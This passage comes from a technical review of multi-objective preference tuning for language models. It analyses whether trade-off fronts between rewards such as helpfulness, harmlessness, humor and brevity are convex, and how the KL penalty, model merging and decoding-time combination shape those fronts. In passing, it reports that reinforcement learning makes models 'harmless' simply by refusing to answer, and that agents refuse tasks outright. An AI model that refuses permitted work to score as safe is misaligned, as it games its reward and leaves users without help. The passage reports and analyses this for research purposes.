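Other responses can bend the curve outward. If the third response scores (0.7, 0.7) instead of (0, 0), the specialists move to (0.822, 0.308) and its mirror image, and the balanced policy moves to (0.585, 0.585), above the specialists' midpoint of (0.565, 0.565). Expanding the formula for large β explains the difference. The leading term is again S w/β, where S is the covariance of the rewards under the reference policy, so a strong penalty makes any sweep nearly straight, and the next term adds the bend. In symmetric cases like these, the curve bends inward if responses with a high total reward tend to have unequal scores on the two rewards, and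 outward if the scores tend to be similar.

### A front with three dimensions

These dents are consistent with the convexity proof because the penalized objective has three quantities, two rewards to raise and a KL distance to lower. Training with weights w₁ and w₂ and penalty β maximizes a weighted sum of all three, so each exact optimum is a supported point of the three-dimensional front. A plot of the two rewards projects some of these points onto a plane, where a point that is supported in three dimensions can lie in a dent.

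So a sweep can reach points that are not supported in the reward plane, such as the balanced policy at (0.422, 0.422). For every choice of linear weights, a specialist has a higher weighted reward than this policy, yet a run with equal weights produces it. This requires a large enough penalty. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, shows that with a finite set of responses, as the penalty shrinks, the tuned policy puts nearly all its probability on the response with the highest weighted reward, provided that response is unique. In the three-response example, any weight above one half on the first reward then leads to (1, 0), and the sweep can reach the points in between only when the weight is exactly one half.

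Subtracting β × KL from both rewards before plotting also removes the dents. In the Gaussian example, this moves the specialists to (0.5, −1) and (−1, 0.5) and the balanced policy to (0.125, 0.125), which is 0.75 above the line between them. Jiang and colleagues proved that linear weights can cover this front between penalized rewards. The plot represents the training objective fairly, but users only receive the responses, so it doesn't replace a plot of the unpenalized rewards.

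### Scoring runs by their own weights

Many evaluations take the policy trained for certain weights and score it by the same weighted sum of rewards. On a straight front, this score is always highest at one of the ends, unless all points tie. In the Gaussian example with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the policy trained for those weights is at (0.4, 0.1) and scores 0.28. The first specialist, at (1, −0.5), scores 0.40 with the same weights.

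The policy trained for the weights is better than the specialist by the standard it was trained on, which includes the KL penalty. The specialist has a KL of 0.5 and the other policy has a KL of 0.14. After the penalty, the specialist scores −0.10 and the policy trained for the weights scores 0.14. The specialist's lead before the penalty therefore doesn't mean that training on the combined reward failed, or that combining rewards is pointless. A table of decoding results in Shi and colleagues' paper shows the same pattern, with a specialist ahead of a balanced policy on the balanced weights.

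The penalized scores also provide a check on training. For any pair of weights, the run trained with those weights should have the highest weighted reward minus β × KL of all the runs in the sweep. If another run has a higher score by more than the sampling error, training stopped short of the optimum. If none does, the penalty alone may explain a dent in the plotted rewards. The check requires only the average rewards and KL of each run, but readers can't do it if a paper reports only rewards.

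### Comparing policies at equal KL

Holding KL fixed removes this source of dents for any distribution of rewards. The KL of a coin flip between two policies is at most the average of their KLs, so if both policies are within a KL budget, the coin flip is too. The coin-flip argument therefore applies within the budget, and linear weights can reach the whole front if β is adjusted for each pair of weights.

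In the three-response example, the specialists' KL of 0.433 is enough for a policy to give each of the first two responses half the time and never give the worthless one. That policy is at (0.5, 0.5), about 0.11 above the line between the specialists. In the equal-β sweep, the balanced policy was 0.05 below the same line. If a front still dips below the line when policies are compared at equal KL, the dip must have another cause, such as limited capacity, incomplete training or noise.

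Research on a single reward has long treated KL as part of the result. Rafailov and colleagues argue that a slightly higher reward isn't necessarily desirable if it comes with a much higher KL, so they compare methods by plotting reward against KL. They tuned GPT-2-large to write positive movie reviews in 22 runs. For PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, they set target KL values of 3, 6, 9 and 12, and for their own method, DPO, they varied β from 0.05 to 5. Every 100 training steps, they measured the average reward and KL on test prompts. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every KL, even when PPO trained on the true reward, so its advantage could not have come from moving further from the reference policy.

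Plotting reward against KL helps compare methods only if the KL measures the same thing for each. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues (2026) swept β for their method, DAR, and for existing reinforcement learning methods on summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness. DAR's curve was the highest on all three tasks. But the KL plotted for DAR blends the distance from the starting model with the distance from the policy's own latest version, whereas the existing methods penalize distance from the starting model. A policy can move far from the starting model in small steps and still have a low blended KL, so the plot doesn't establish that DAR earns more reward at the same distance from the starting model. The plotted lines are also quadratic fits, so their curvature comes partly from the fitting.

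With two rewards, the equivalent would be to tune β separately for each pair of weights until every run reaches the same KL, or to train at several values of β and compare runs with similar KL. Both require more training runs than a single sweep. Reporting the KL next to each point takes almost no extra computation when the tuned model generates its own samples, and it lets readers see whether the middle of a curve is low because the policies there are worse or because they have stayed closer to the reference model.

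Some methods make the KL difficult to measure. Shi and colleagues combine specialist models' predictions and pick the highest-scoring token at each step. This gives a response but no distribution to sample from, which they say makes the KL impossible to measure directly. They plot only the rewards and print example responses as evidence that the combined model has stayed close to the reference policy. The examples can rule out gibberish, but they can't show whether two points on a curve are equally far from the reference policy.

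## Fronts measured by training for each set of weights

The most direct way to measure a trade-off front is to train a policy for each of a series of weights and plot the average rewards. This takes a lot of compute. Zhou and colleagues needed 13.8 GPU-hours to train one safety policy on weighted rewards with reinforcement learning, so a sweep of six weights at two penalty strengths would take about 166 GPU-hours. Their method, MODPO, takes 4.0 GPU-hours per policy. Like DPO, it trains on human comparisons for one quality, but it adjusts each comparison by the weighted difference between the two responses' scores on the other reward. In theory, its optimum is the exponentially tilted policy from the previous section.

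Other researchers save compute by training a single policy that takes the reward weights as an input, as Panacea does. Among published fronts of both kinds, some bulge outward, some are nearly straight, and some are too short to have a meaningful shape because the rewards barely conflict. Researchers have mostly judged the shape by eye, and few publish the scores needed to calculate a chord gap.

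### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Panacea and MODPO both have sweeps for this pair. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) adds a third. Its method, MO-ODPO, writes the weights into the prompt as text. At each training step, the policy produces two responses, and DPO shifts it toward the one with the higher weighted reward.

| Method | Policies | Training data | Scored by | Weights | β | Repeats |
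|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panacea | One for all weights | BeaverTails | Two reward models | 11 | 0.02 | Three seeds on Llama 2 |
| MODPO | One per weight | 10,000 examples from BeaverTails | Two reward models, then GPT-3 and GPT-4 | 6 | 0.1 and 0.5 | Two penalty strengths |
| MO-ODPO | One for all weights | Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues | Two reward models | 11 | 0.01 | Two sizes of PaLM 2 |

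The values of β are not comparable across rows because the rewards have different scales.

Zhong and colleagues started from 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2 that they had tuned to follow instructions. They scored Panacea at weights of (0, 1), (0.1, 0.9) and so on up to (1, 0). On Llama 1, they also trained a separate model for each of the eleven pairs of weights. They describe Panacea's fronts as smooth and convex on Llama 1 and across the three seeds on Llama 2. They base this on the plots and give no measure of convexity.

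Panacea's design accounts for some of the front's smoothness. The reward weights multiply fixed matrices in each layer, so changing them moves the model's parameters along a straight line and changes its behavior gradually. Eleven separate training runs aren't linked in this way, and each has its own training error. A smooth front can still have a dent, so smoothness isn't evidence of convexity.

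Researchers usually treat the separate models as an upper bound, because each is trained for only one pair of weights. But Panacea's front was better and smoother than theirs, which Zhong and colleagues suggest may be because training on one quality helps with the other. Unless Panacea moved further from the reference policy, the separate models weren't the best attainable policies for their weights, so a dent in their front could have come from incomplete training.

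The front's shape also changed during training. Zhong and colleagues plotted Panacea's front at several stages and found that the model learned harmlessness quickly and helpfulness later. Some early points were dominated by others, and the front became broad and convex only toward the end.

The bulge is good for users of Panacea, but it doesn't test the paper's theorem, because the theorem is about rewards after the KL penalty and the plot leaves the penalty out.

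Zhou and colleagues trained MODPO at weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. In their first test, they used two existing reward models instead of human judges to relabel the training data and score the results. MODPO tended to do better on helpfulness and reinforcement learning slightly better on harmlessness. Their explanation for the harmlessness result is that a model can be harmless simply by refusing to answer, and reinforcement learning easily finds this strategy.

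Each policy was tested every tenth of an epoch, and the plots show only the results on the front. This filtering hides failed runs and favors checkpoints that scored well by luck. It doesn't hide dents, since a point in a dent can be undominated. The plotted curve can also combine checkpoints at different distances from the reference policy, so it need not be the result of training at a single β.

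Their second test avoids part of this problem. They trained on the original human labels and kept every evaluated policy at a KL of about 15 nats (KL measured with natural logarithms). GPT-3 then judged helpfulness and GPT-4 judged harmlessness, both comparing the policy's responses with the starting model's. At equal KL, the coin-flip argument rules out dents in the best attainable front of win rates. But Zhou and colleagues use the plot to compare methods, and they find MODPO only marginally ahead of reinforcement learning.

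Gupta and colleagues also compare fronts mainly by which lies further out. Theirs lay further out than every alternative except one that merges specialists, and they describe its points as evenly spaced, which is indirect evidence about its shape. They scaled the rewards to roughly 0 to 1 and set β to 0.01, so at the exact optimum, a lead of 0.1 in weighted reward would multiply a response's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With so weak a penalty, the results should jump from one end of a straight or dented front to the other at some weight. Evenly spaced points therefore suggest a bulge, but they could also come from a policy that hasn't finished training or that responds only loosely to the numbers in its prompt.

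Gupta and colleagues used Rewards-in-Context as a baseline, which puts target reward values in the prompt instead of the weights MO-ODPO uses. It trains by imitating selected responses, first from existing data and then from its own output. They found its front competitive but say that it soon stopped improving. Because the user asks for a pair of rewards, the method doesn't have to maximize a weighted sum, so its points could in principle lie in a dent in the front that linear weights would skip. They also discuss Conditional Language Policy, which samples weights during training and uses them to combine separate parameters for each reward. This method is closer to Panacea and tries to maximize a weighted sum.

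### A straight line for agents

The clearest report of a straight trade-off front comes from models that use tools to carry out tasks. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used 144 simulated tasks. In one, the model is asked to increase a patient's medication but isn't told the new dose. An evaluator model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

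Plaut used DPO to train four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The training targeted safety alone, helpfulness alone, one and then the other in either order, or the average of the two. With two values of β, this gives 40 combinations of model and training. Each result is an average over three seeds and two evaluators, with 72 held-out tasks per seed. Plaut plotted the change in each model's two scores after training. The points followed a declining line with an R² of 0.77, and no model clearly improved on both scores. Models trained on the average fell on the same line.

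If the front really is a straight line, training on both qualities achieved about as much as choosing at random, for each task, between a model trained only for safety and one trained only for helpfulness. The reward weights would also be a poor way to control the trade-off, because every point on a straight front has the same weighted total reward at the same setting of the weights.

However, an R² of 0.77 is weak evidence that the front is straight. Points spread evenly along a quarter circle, which is strongly curved, give a straight-line fit with an R² of 0.84, whether the arc bulges outward or inward. A fitted line also runs through the middle of the points, while a front is their outer edge. Because the plot combines four models, a bend in one could cancel a bend in another.

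For each model and β, only three results correspond to linear weights (safety alone, helpfulness alone and the average), so this was not a sweep of weights either. The other results depend on the order of training. When Plaut trained for safety first and helpfulness second, 84% of the safety gain remained. In the reverse order, at most 11% of the helpfulness gain remained on average. Two policies trained on the same two goals can therefore end up far apart on the line.

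Better behavior was possible. In Plaut's list of typical scores, refusing outright earns 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, while completing the task unsafely earns at most 1 for safety but 3 for helpfulness. An agent that notices missing information and offers the user clear options earns 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. At a helpfulness of 2, the line between the first two responses is at a safety of at most 1.67, so the third has a chord gap of at least +1.33. One evaluator gave GPT-5, which had none of Plaut's training, 2.28 for safety and 2.66 for helpfulness. It gave Phi 4, one of the four starting models, 1.28 and 2.16.

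The training data included attempts that were both safe and helpful, but the trained models didn't learn to imitate them, possibly because there were few examples. Training on the average of the two scores used about 2,100 or 3,600 comparisons, depending on the evaluator, while training on a single score used more than 10,000. The two scores were almost uncorrelated across the attempts in the data (R² of 0.01), so the scoring itself doesn't explain the decline. The line shows only the results of this training on these models, and the best attainable front probably lies well above it.

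### Helpfulness against brevity

How researchers turn response length into a reward affects the front's shape. In a second experiment on Llama 2, Zhong and colleagues added a conciseness reward to the rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. A response of up to 50 tokens gets the maximum of 4 points and loses one point for each further 50 tokens, so a 300-token response scores −1. Under this rule, if each extra token adds less helpfulness than the one before, the trade-off between helpfulness and conciseness will bulge outward for each prompt.

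They scored the policy at 21 sets of weights, spaced 0.2 apart, and describe the points as very evenly distributed. Points from merged specialists clustered in one corner. With three rewards, the front is a surface, and a dent in a surface is much harder to see than a dent in a curve. The even spacing shows that the weights give good control over the policy, but it doesn't establish that the surface is convex.

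Gupta and colleagues tested a related pair of rewards on summaries of Reddit posts. One reward model scored overall quality and tended to give comprehensive summaries higher scores. The other scored whether the post supported the summary and tended to give short summaries higher scores. MO-ODPO again produced a broad front with well-spaced points for both sizes of PaLM 2.

Directional Preference Alignment, the method in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, trades helpfulness against verbosity. Its weights lie on a circle, which tends to make a sweep over them look more convex. The effect is larger when the two rewards tend to rise together, as helpfulness and verbosity plausibly do, because a longer answer often contains more useful information.

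Suppose that the rewards are Gaussian with unit variances and a correlation of 0.5, and that β is 1. The specialists are at (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). With weights that sum to one, the balanced policy is at (0.75, 0.75), on the line between them. With weights on a circle, it is at (1.06, 1.06) and beats both specialists on both rewards, because it moves further from the reference policy, with a KL of 0.75 compared with 0.5 for each specialist. The balanced policy beats both specialists in this way for any correlation above about 0.41.

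### Fronts too short to have a shape

Zhou and colleagues also tuned models to answer questions from passages of text. They paired a reward for overall human preference with one for relevance, factual accuracy or completeness, and trained at four weights for each pair. Giving more weight to the specific quality did little harm to overall preference, so there is little trade-off front to measure.

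The chord gap of a point on the front can't be larger than the difference between the two ends on the second reward. If the ends differ by 0.05, any dent is less than 0.05 deep, and a small scoring error can hide it or create a false one. A test of convexity on such a pair of rewards therefore has almost no power to find a dent. Users also lose little from such a dent, at least if their utility changes gradually with the rewards, because all the policies on the front are nearly equally good on one of the two qualities.

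This experiment was also limited because the same reward models guided the training and scored the results. Zhou and colleagues chose a fairly large β of 0.5 to discourage the policies from exploiting the reward models, but a strong penalty also keeps all the policies close to the starting model, which shortens the front.

### Pairs with humor

Humor seems to conflict with other qualities more than relevance does, but the result depends on how the model is scored. Zhong and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer the same instructions in humorous, philosophical and helpful styles. They trained Panacea to imitate all three and tested it at 21 sets of weights. Its score for each style was its average loss on test responses in that style, which is low when the model gives those responses a high probability. Panacea's front was far better than the front from merged specialist models.

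This score makes the conflict look much smaller than it would be for users. Suppose a policy chooses one of three specialists at random and lets it write the whole response. The policy gives every humorous response at least a third of the probability that the humor specialist gives it, so its loss exceeds the specialist's by at most ln 3, or about 1.1, per response. For a 100-token response, that is at most 0.011 per token, which is tiny compared with Panacea's average weighted loss of 0.42. The policy therefore nearly matches each specialist's loss on that specialist's style, and the best attainable front is close to a single point, even though a user who wanted humor would get it only about a third of the time.

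*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) reports scores from reward models, which are more informative here. Its method, MOPO, maximizes preference on a primary quality without using fixed weights, while keeping each of the other qualities above a threshold that it raises as training proceeds.

They motivate it with two artificial problems in which a policy sees a number x and picks a number y between 0 and 1. They report that in these problems, DPO on a weighted reward missed large parts of the front. In one problem, the rewards are (x + y)² and log((1 + x)/(1 + y)). For x = 0, choosing y = 0, 0.5 or 1 gives (0, 0), (0.25, −0.41) or (1, −0.69). The middle choice has a chord gap of −0.23, so linear weights never select it, though a threshold on the second reward can. In the other problem, both rewards are concave functions of y, so the front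 for a given x bulges outward. Linear weights can reach all of that front, so any missing parts must have come from the training method.

The main experiment used phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, tuned on Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues. Three public reward models scored the responses to 2,000 test prompts, and the scores are normalized. The specialists scored as follows.

| Specialist | Helpfulness | Humor | Harmlessness |
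|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| Humor | −0.81 | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| Harmlessness | −0.79 | −0.92 | 0.42 |

The next table lists the policies trained on all three qualities. Its last three columns give chord gaps calculated from the printed scores. Each gap is measured against the line between the two relevant specialists, in units of the second reward named.

| Method | Helpfulness | Humor | Harmlessness | Gap, helpfulness–harmlessness | Gap, helpfulness–humor | Gap, humor–harmlessness |
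|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 | +0.24 | +0.42 | +0.39 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.20 | +0.19 | +0.14 | +0.34 |
| Hypervolume maximization | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.11 | +0.03 | 0.00 | +0.23 |
| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 | +0.01 | −0.11 | +0.13 |
| DPO on pairs where the rewards agree | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.05 | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.14 |

Most of the gaps are positive. The main exception is MODPO, which is 0.11 below the line for helpfulness and humor. This apparent dent comes from leaving out harmlessness, which MODPO was also trained for. With three rewards, the proper test is whether a method is above the plane through the three specialists. At weights of about 0.131 for helpfulness, 0.315 for humor and 0.554 for harmlessness, every specialist has a weighted sum of −0.16. MODPO's is 0.02, MOPO's is 0.21, and the other three methods are in between, so all five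 are above the plane.

This test is easy to pass because the specialists score so badly on the qualities they weren't trained for. For example, the harmlessness specialist scores −0.92 on humor. A policy that scored zero on everything would also be above the plane, and only 0.02 below MODPO. The positive gaps show that training one policy on all three qualities is better than switching between these specialists, but not that the front is convex between one compromise and the next.

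Comparing points from different methods can create a dent in the front. None of the other policies dominates Rewards-in-Context, which has the highest harmlessness of the five. But using MOPO for 88% of responses and the harmlessness specialist for the rest would give (0.25, 0.08, 0.20), which is at least as good as Rewards-in-Context on every reward. No linear weights select Rewards-in-Context from this set of points. This is probably because the two methods used different training procedures and MOPO was more effective overall. MOPO also updates its reference policy during training, so its penalty doesn't hold it near the starting model as a fixed reference would.

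The doctoral thesis *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) repeats the comparison for phi-1.5 and extends it to OpenChat-3.5, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It gives scores for six methods on each model, and all 24 policies beat an equal three-way mixture of the specialists on every reward, so the first result isn't specific to one small model.

The exact sizes of the gaps are less certain. The earlier paper gives MOPO scores of (0.39, 0.22, 0.17) for phi-1.5, but the thesis lists those scores under Mistral-7B and gives phi-1.5 about half as much, (0.20, 0.10, 0.09). In separate tests with two rewards, Agnihotri reports standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.08 over five runs. With that much variation, gaps of 0.01 to 0.03, like several in the table above, are too small to distinguish from zero.

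The plotted fronts in the earlier paper are harder to interpret than the printed scores. Agnihotri and colleagues divided 3,000 test prompts into six clusters and plotted the average rewards for each cluster. Two points from the same method can therefore differ even if the policy is the same, because the prompts in one cluster are easier to answer humorously or safely. In the thesis, Agnihotri traced MOPO's front by varying its threshold, which changes the policy, but the points are still averages over clusters. A curve through these points mixes differences between prompts with differences between policies, so we can't tell from its shape whether the trade-off front is convex.

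## Fronts measured by merging models or combining them at decoding

Training a separate policy for each set of reward weights takes one training run per point on the front. Another approach is to train one specialist model per reward and combine the specialists to produce every compromise, so two runs yield a whole curve for two rewards. The shape of that curve depends on how well the method combines models, as well as on the trade-off itself.

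Each point is a policy that someone could run, so a positive chord gap is direct evidence that the best attainable front lies above the line at that point. A negative gap is much weaker evidence that the front falls below the line, because choosing between the specialists at random would reach the line.

### Averaging the specialists' parameters

Rame and colleagues' method, rewarded soups, starts from one instruction-tuned model, tunes a copy of it for each reward, and takes a weighted average of the copies' parameters. With two rewards and a coefficient of 0.3 on the first copy, each merged parameter is 0.3 times its value in the first copy plus 0.7 times its value in the second. Varying the coefficient from 0 to 1 traces a front without further training, and each merged model takes no more compute to run than a single copy.

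The method relies on two working hypotheses. The first is that the merged model scores at least the interpolated reward on every reward, where the interpolated reward is the average of the specialists' scores weighted by the merging coefficients. The second is that the merged models cover the whole front that the training procedure can reach.

The first hypothesis is stricter than the chord-gap test because it requires each of the merged model's rewards to be at least the interpolated value. The interpolated rewards are the expected rewards from choosing between the specialists at random, so they lie on the line, and a merged model that satisfies the hypothesis can't be below it. But a model above the line can still violate the hypothesis. If the specialists are at (0, 10) and (10, 0), an equal merge at (8, 4) has a chord gap of +2, yet its second reward is below the interpolated value of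 5. Rame and colleagues treat a front above the line as confirmation of the hypothesis, so they checked only the weaker condition for their language models.

"Rewarded Soups" tuned LLaMA-7B with reinforcement learning to summarize news and Reddit posts, answer Stack Exchange questions, write movie reviews and act as a conversational assistant. In each two-reward test, the front from merging two models, each tuned on one of the rewards, was above the straight line between those models and passed through the point that came from training on the average of the two rewards.

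Only the two summarization tasks had a full sweep of retrained models for comparison. On news, the area over the curve was 0.367 for merging and 0.340 for retraining, as given earlier. On Reddit posts, it was 1.176 for merging and 1.186 for retraining. Lower is better, so merging was about 8% worse on news and 1% better on Reddit posts, though a 1% difference could easily be noise. These two tasks are also the most informative about trade-offs, because one reward model scored completeness and the other factuality. In the other tasks, both reward models scored whether the response was adequate, so their scores were less likely to conflict.

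Rame and colleagues partly explain the bulge by proving that both hypotheses hold approximately if the rewards are quadratic functions of the parameters with matching directions of curvature, which is plausible when tuning moves the parameters only a little. For example, suppose a model has one parameter θ and its rewards are −θ² and −(θ − 2)². The specialists, at θ = 0 and θ = 2, score (0, −4) and (−4, 0). The merged model, at θ = 1, scores (−1, −1), which is 2 above the line between the specialists' scores. Each reward falls slowly near its peak and faster farther away, so a model halfway between the two peaks loses less than half as much on each reward as the specialist for the other reward does.

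That argument holds only if the specialists are close to the peaks of their rewards. A KL penalty can keep them well below those peaks, and then the first hypothesis can fail even if merging works perfectly. In the earlier example with three responses and β = 0.5, suppose the model's only parameters are the three logits. The specialists' logits are (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), and their average, (1, 1, 0), is the exact optimum for equal weights. The merged model scores 0.422 on each reward, less than the 0.447 obtained by interpolating the specialists' rewards.

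### Combining the specialists' predictions

Multi-objective decoding (MOD), the method of Shi and colleagues, keeps the specialists separate. At each step, MOD raises each specialist's next-token probabilities to the power of that specialist's weight, multiplies the results together for each token, and picks the token with the highest product. This is the same as picking the token with the highest weighted average of the logits. MOD needs no retraining when the weights change, but it has to run every specialist for every token, whereas choosing a specialist by coin flip requires running only one per response.

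For exact specialists, the product of whole-response probabilities gives the optimum for the penalized objective, but multiplying one token at a time only approximates it. Suppose both specialists open with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40%. After "Yes", each gives a probability of 99% to its own continuation and 1% to the other's, while after "No" their probabilities are identical. With equal weights, MOD opens with "Yes" and must then use a continuation to which one specialist gives only 1%. The product over whole responses instead puts 77% of the probability on the "No" response. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may degrade performance.

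A combined model can score higher or lower than all of its components. Shi and colleagues used MOD to combine a coding model with two models tuned for safety and general quality. With nearly equal weights, the combination scored 55.7 on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 49.4 for the best single model. On a coding benchmark it scored 22.0, compared with 26.2 for the worst single model. With a weight of 0.75 on the coding model, the coding score was 45.1, above the coding model's own 41.7. These scores are benchmark accuracies, not rewards, but they show that how well the models combine can matter more than the trade-off between them.

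### Why averaged parameters can miss the optimum

Shi and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that for some networks and rewards, no merging coefficients produce the optimal policy. This holds for the KL penalty and for most of the alternatives they consider.

The proof for the KL penalty uses three responses, each with its own reward of 1, and a small two-layer network. Each specialist gives its own response a logit of 1 by multiplying a 1 in the first layer by a 1 in the second. Merging scales both layers, so a specialist with coefficient λ contributes a logit of λ² instead of λ. With β = 1 and reward weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the optimal logits rise in steps of 1/3. To match them, the coefficients would have to be at least 0, 0.58 and 0.82, which add up to 1.39, but merging coefficients must add up to 1. Using the reward weights as coefficients gives logits of 0, 0.11 and 0.44, so the merged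 model stays too close to the reference policy.

In a second demonstration, using real language models, Shi and colleagues tuned two T5-large models, one for relevance and one for factuality, then reversed the signs of two sets of attention matrices in the last two layers of one model. Attention depends on the product of these matrices, so the model's behavior didn't change. MOD's front was unaffected, but the merged front became noticeably worse. The same two policies can therefore have different merged fronts, depending on how the networks store them. Tuning from a shared starting point is unlikely to reverse signs like this, so the experiment shows that merging can fail, but not how often.

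In the same paper, Shi and colleagues ran experiments with ordinary training on HelpSteer, a dataset with ratings for several attributes. They tuned Mistral-7B specialists for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, stopping early to test imperfect specialists. They repeated this with four penalties: KL and three other measures of distance from the reference policy. The table averages the three trained attributes, using the printed scores for 200 prompts and equal weights.

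| Penalty | MOD | Merging | Worst specialist | Mean of specialists | Best specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 51.40 | 49.08 | 49.52 | 50.21 | 50.66 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 51.44 | 49.05 | 49.92 | 50.23 | 50.62 |
| 0.3-divergence | 48.60 | 45.34 | 47.54 | 48.57 | 49.48 |
| 0.5-divergence | 48.91 | 42.13 | 44.53 | 47.50 | 49.49 |

The merged model scores below the worst specialist in all four rows, which violates the first hypothesis of rewarded soups. Most of the loss is in verbosity. MOD scores above the specialists' mean in all four rows, though by only 0.03 in one, and above the best specialist in two. Since MOD produces better policies from the same specialists, the merged model's low scores come from averaging parameters, not from a non-convex region of the attainable front.

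### The Helpful Assistant scores

Shi and colleagues' largest table of rewards comes from their Helpful Assistant experiment. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues and used reinforcement learning to train specialists for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. They used public reward models for the training and to score responses to 2,000 test prompts. In plots of each pair of rewards, MOD clearly beat merging every time, but it trailed retraining on harmlessness and humor.

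The MOD paper reports that MOD improved on merging by 12.8% when all three rewards were weighted equally. The comparisons below with the specialists are our own calculations from the paper's printed scores.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness specialist | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Harmlessness specialist | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
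| Humor specialist | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| Coin flip among the three | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| MOD | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Merging | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

MOD is 0.03 better than choosing a specialist at random for each response, and merging is 0.02 worse. The humor specialist alone does better than any of these methods, so a user who values the three qualities equally and cares only about these average scores would do best to use it for every response.

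The same is true at every mixed weighting in the table. The next table gives each policy's weighted reward. The coin flip chooses each specialist with a probability equal to its weight.

| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness, humor) | MOD | Merging | Coin flip | Best specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 1.35 (humor) |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.27 (harmlessness) |
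| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.05 (humor) |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.81 (humor) |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.93 (harmlessness) |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.66 (humor) |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.46 (humor) |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.70 (humor) |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.83 (helpfulness) |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.06 | 1.37 (helpfulness) |

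The reason is that the measured front is almost flat. The test again uses the plane through the three specialists, which all have a weighted reward of 0.355 at weights of about 0.46, 0.40 and 0.14. At those weights, MOD's ten policies score between 0.34 and 0.40, and the ten merged models between 0.36 and 0.40. Nineteen of the twenty are above the plane, but in units of helpfulness the highest is only 0.10 above it and the lowest 0.03 below, while the specialists' helpfulness scores differ by up to 2.74.

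If the front were exactly flat, a specialist would score highest except at a tie, as on the straight fronts described earlier. This front bulges slightly, so compromises can score highest near the tie, but none of the ten weightings is close enough for the policy built for it to beat the best specialist. MOD and merging differ mainly in which points on the surface they reach. At equal weights, MOD is more harmless and humorous than merging but less helpful.

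An equal-β sweep under a KL penalty would produce this pattern. As shown earlier, when rewards are Gaussian, the sweep traces an exactly flat front, and each policy's average rewards equal those from picking a specialist at random with the weights as probabilities. MOD's weighted rewards are up to 0.17 higher than those from random picking. Its rewards tend to be closer to those of the specialist with the largest weight, possibly because choosing the top token at each step exaggerates small differences between token scores.

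The specialists' scores also let us check the Gaussian formula's prediction that tuning for helpfulness changes harmlessness by as much as tuning for harmlessness changes helpfulness. Under the formula, both changes equal the covariance of the two rewards divided by β. The table omits the reference policy's scores, which we would need to calculate each change, but we can compare two sums that contain the same reference scores, so that they cancel. The harmlessness of the helpfulness specialist, the humor of the harmlessness specialist and the helpfulness of the humor specialist add up to −0.65. The humor of the helpfulness specialist, the harmlessness of the humor specialist and the helpfulness of the harmlessness specialist add up to −0.82. The formula predicts that the two sums are equal. The difference of 0.17 is small compared with the specialists' scores, but a single near-match is weak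 evidence.

A firmer conclusion would require the KL of each policy. At equal weights, the humor specialist scores 0.22 higher than MOD. With β = 0.1, MOD would still be better on the penalized objective if the humor specialist's KL were more than 2.2 nats higher than MOD's. The flat front would then be the normal result of the penalty, and a balanced policy with as much KL as the specialists might be well above the plane. If the KLs were about equal, the scores would mean either that both methods combine the specialists poorly or that these rewards conflict so strongly that no balanced policy can do much better.

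The table gives only rewards, which aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. A merged model's KL is no harder to measure than any other language model's. MOD's KL could also be measured if MOD sampled each token in proportion to the product of probabilities instead of always taking the token with the highest product, although that would be a slightly different method.

### Merging models trained on mixed rewards

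One way to address the weaknesses of merging is to change the models being merged. *Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) motivates this with an example in which two rewards are quadratic functions of two parameters. The specialists are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), where their rewards are (0, −20) and (−8, 0). Merging them equally gives the parameters (2, 0) and the rewards (−2, −5). Both rewards are far above the interpolated values of −4 and −10, so the merged model satisfies the first hypothesis of rewarded soups.

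But the merged model isn't on the front, because other parameters give the same first reward of −2 and a higher second reward of about −4.03. The best average reward is −2.6, at (2, −0.6), while the merged model averages −3.5. The second reward falls off faster in one direction than the first does, and averaging the parameters equally doesn't account for this. A merged model can therefore have a positive chord gap and still be far below the attainable front.

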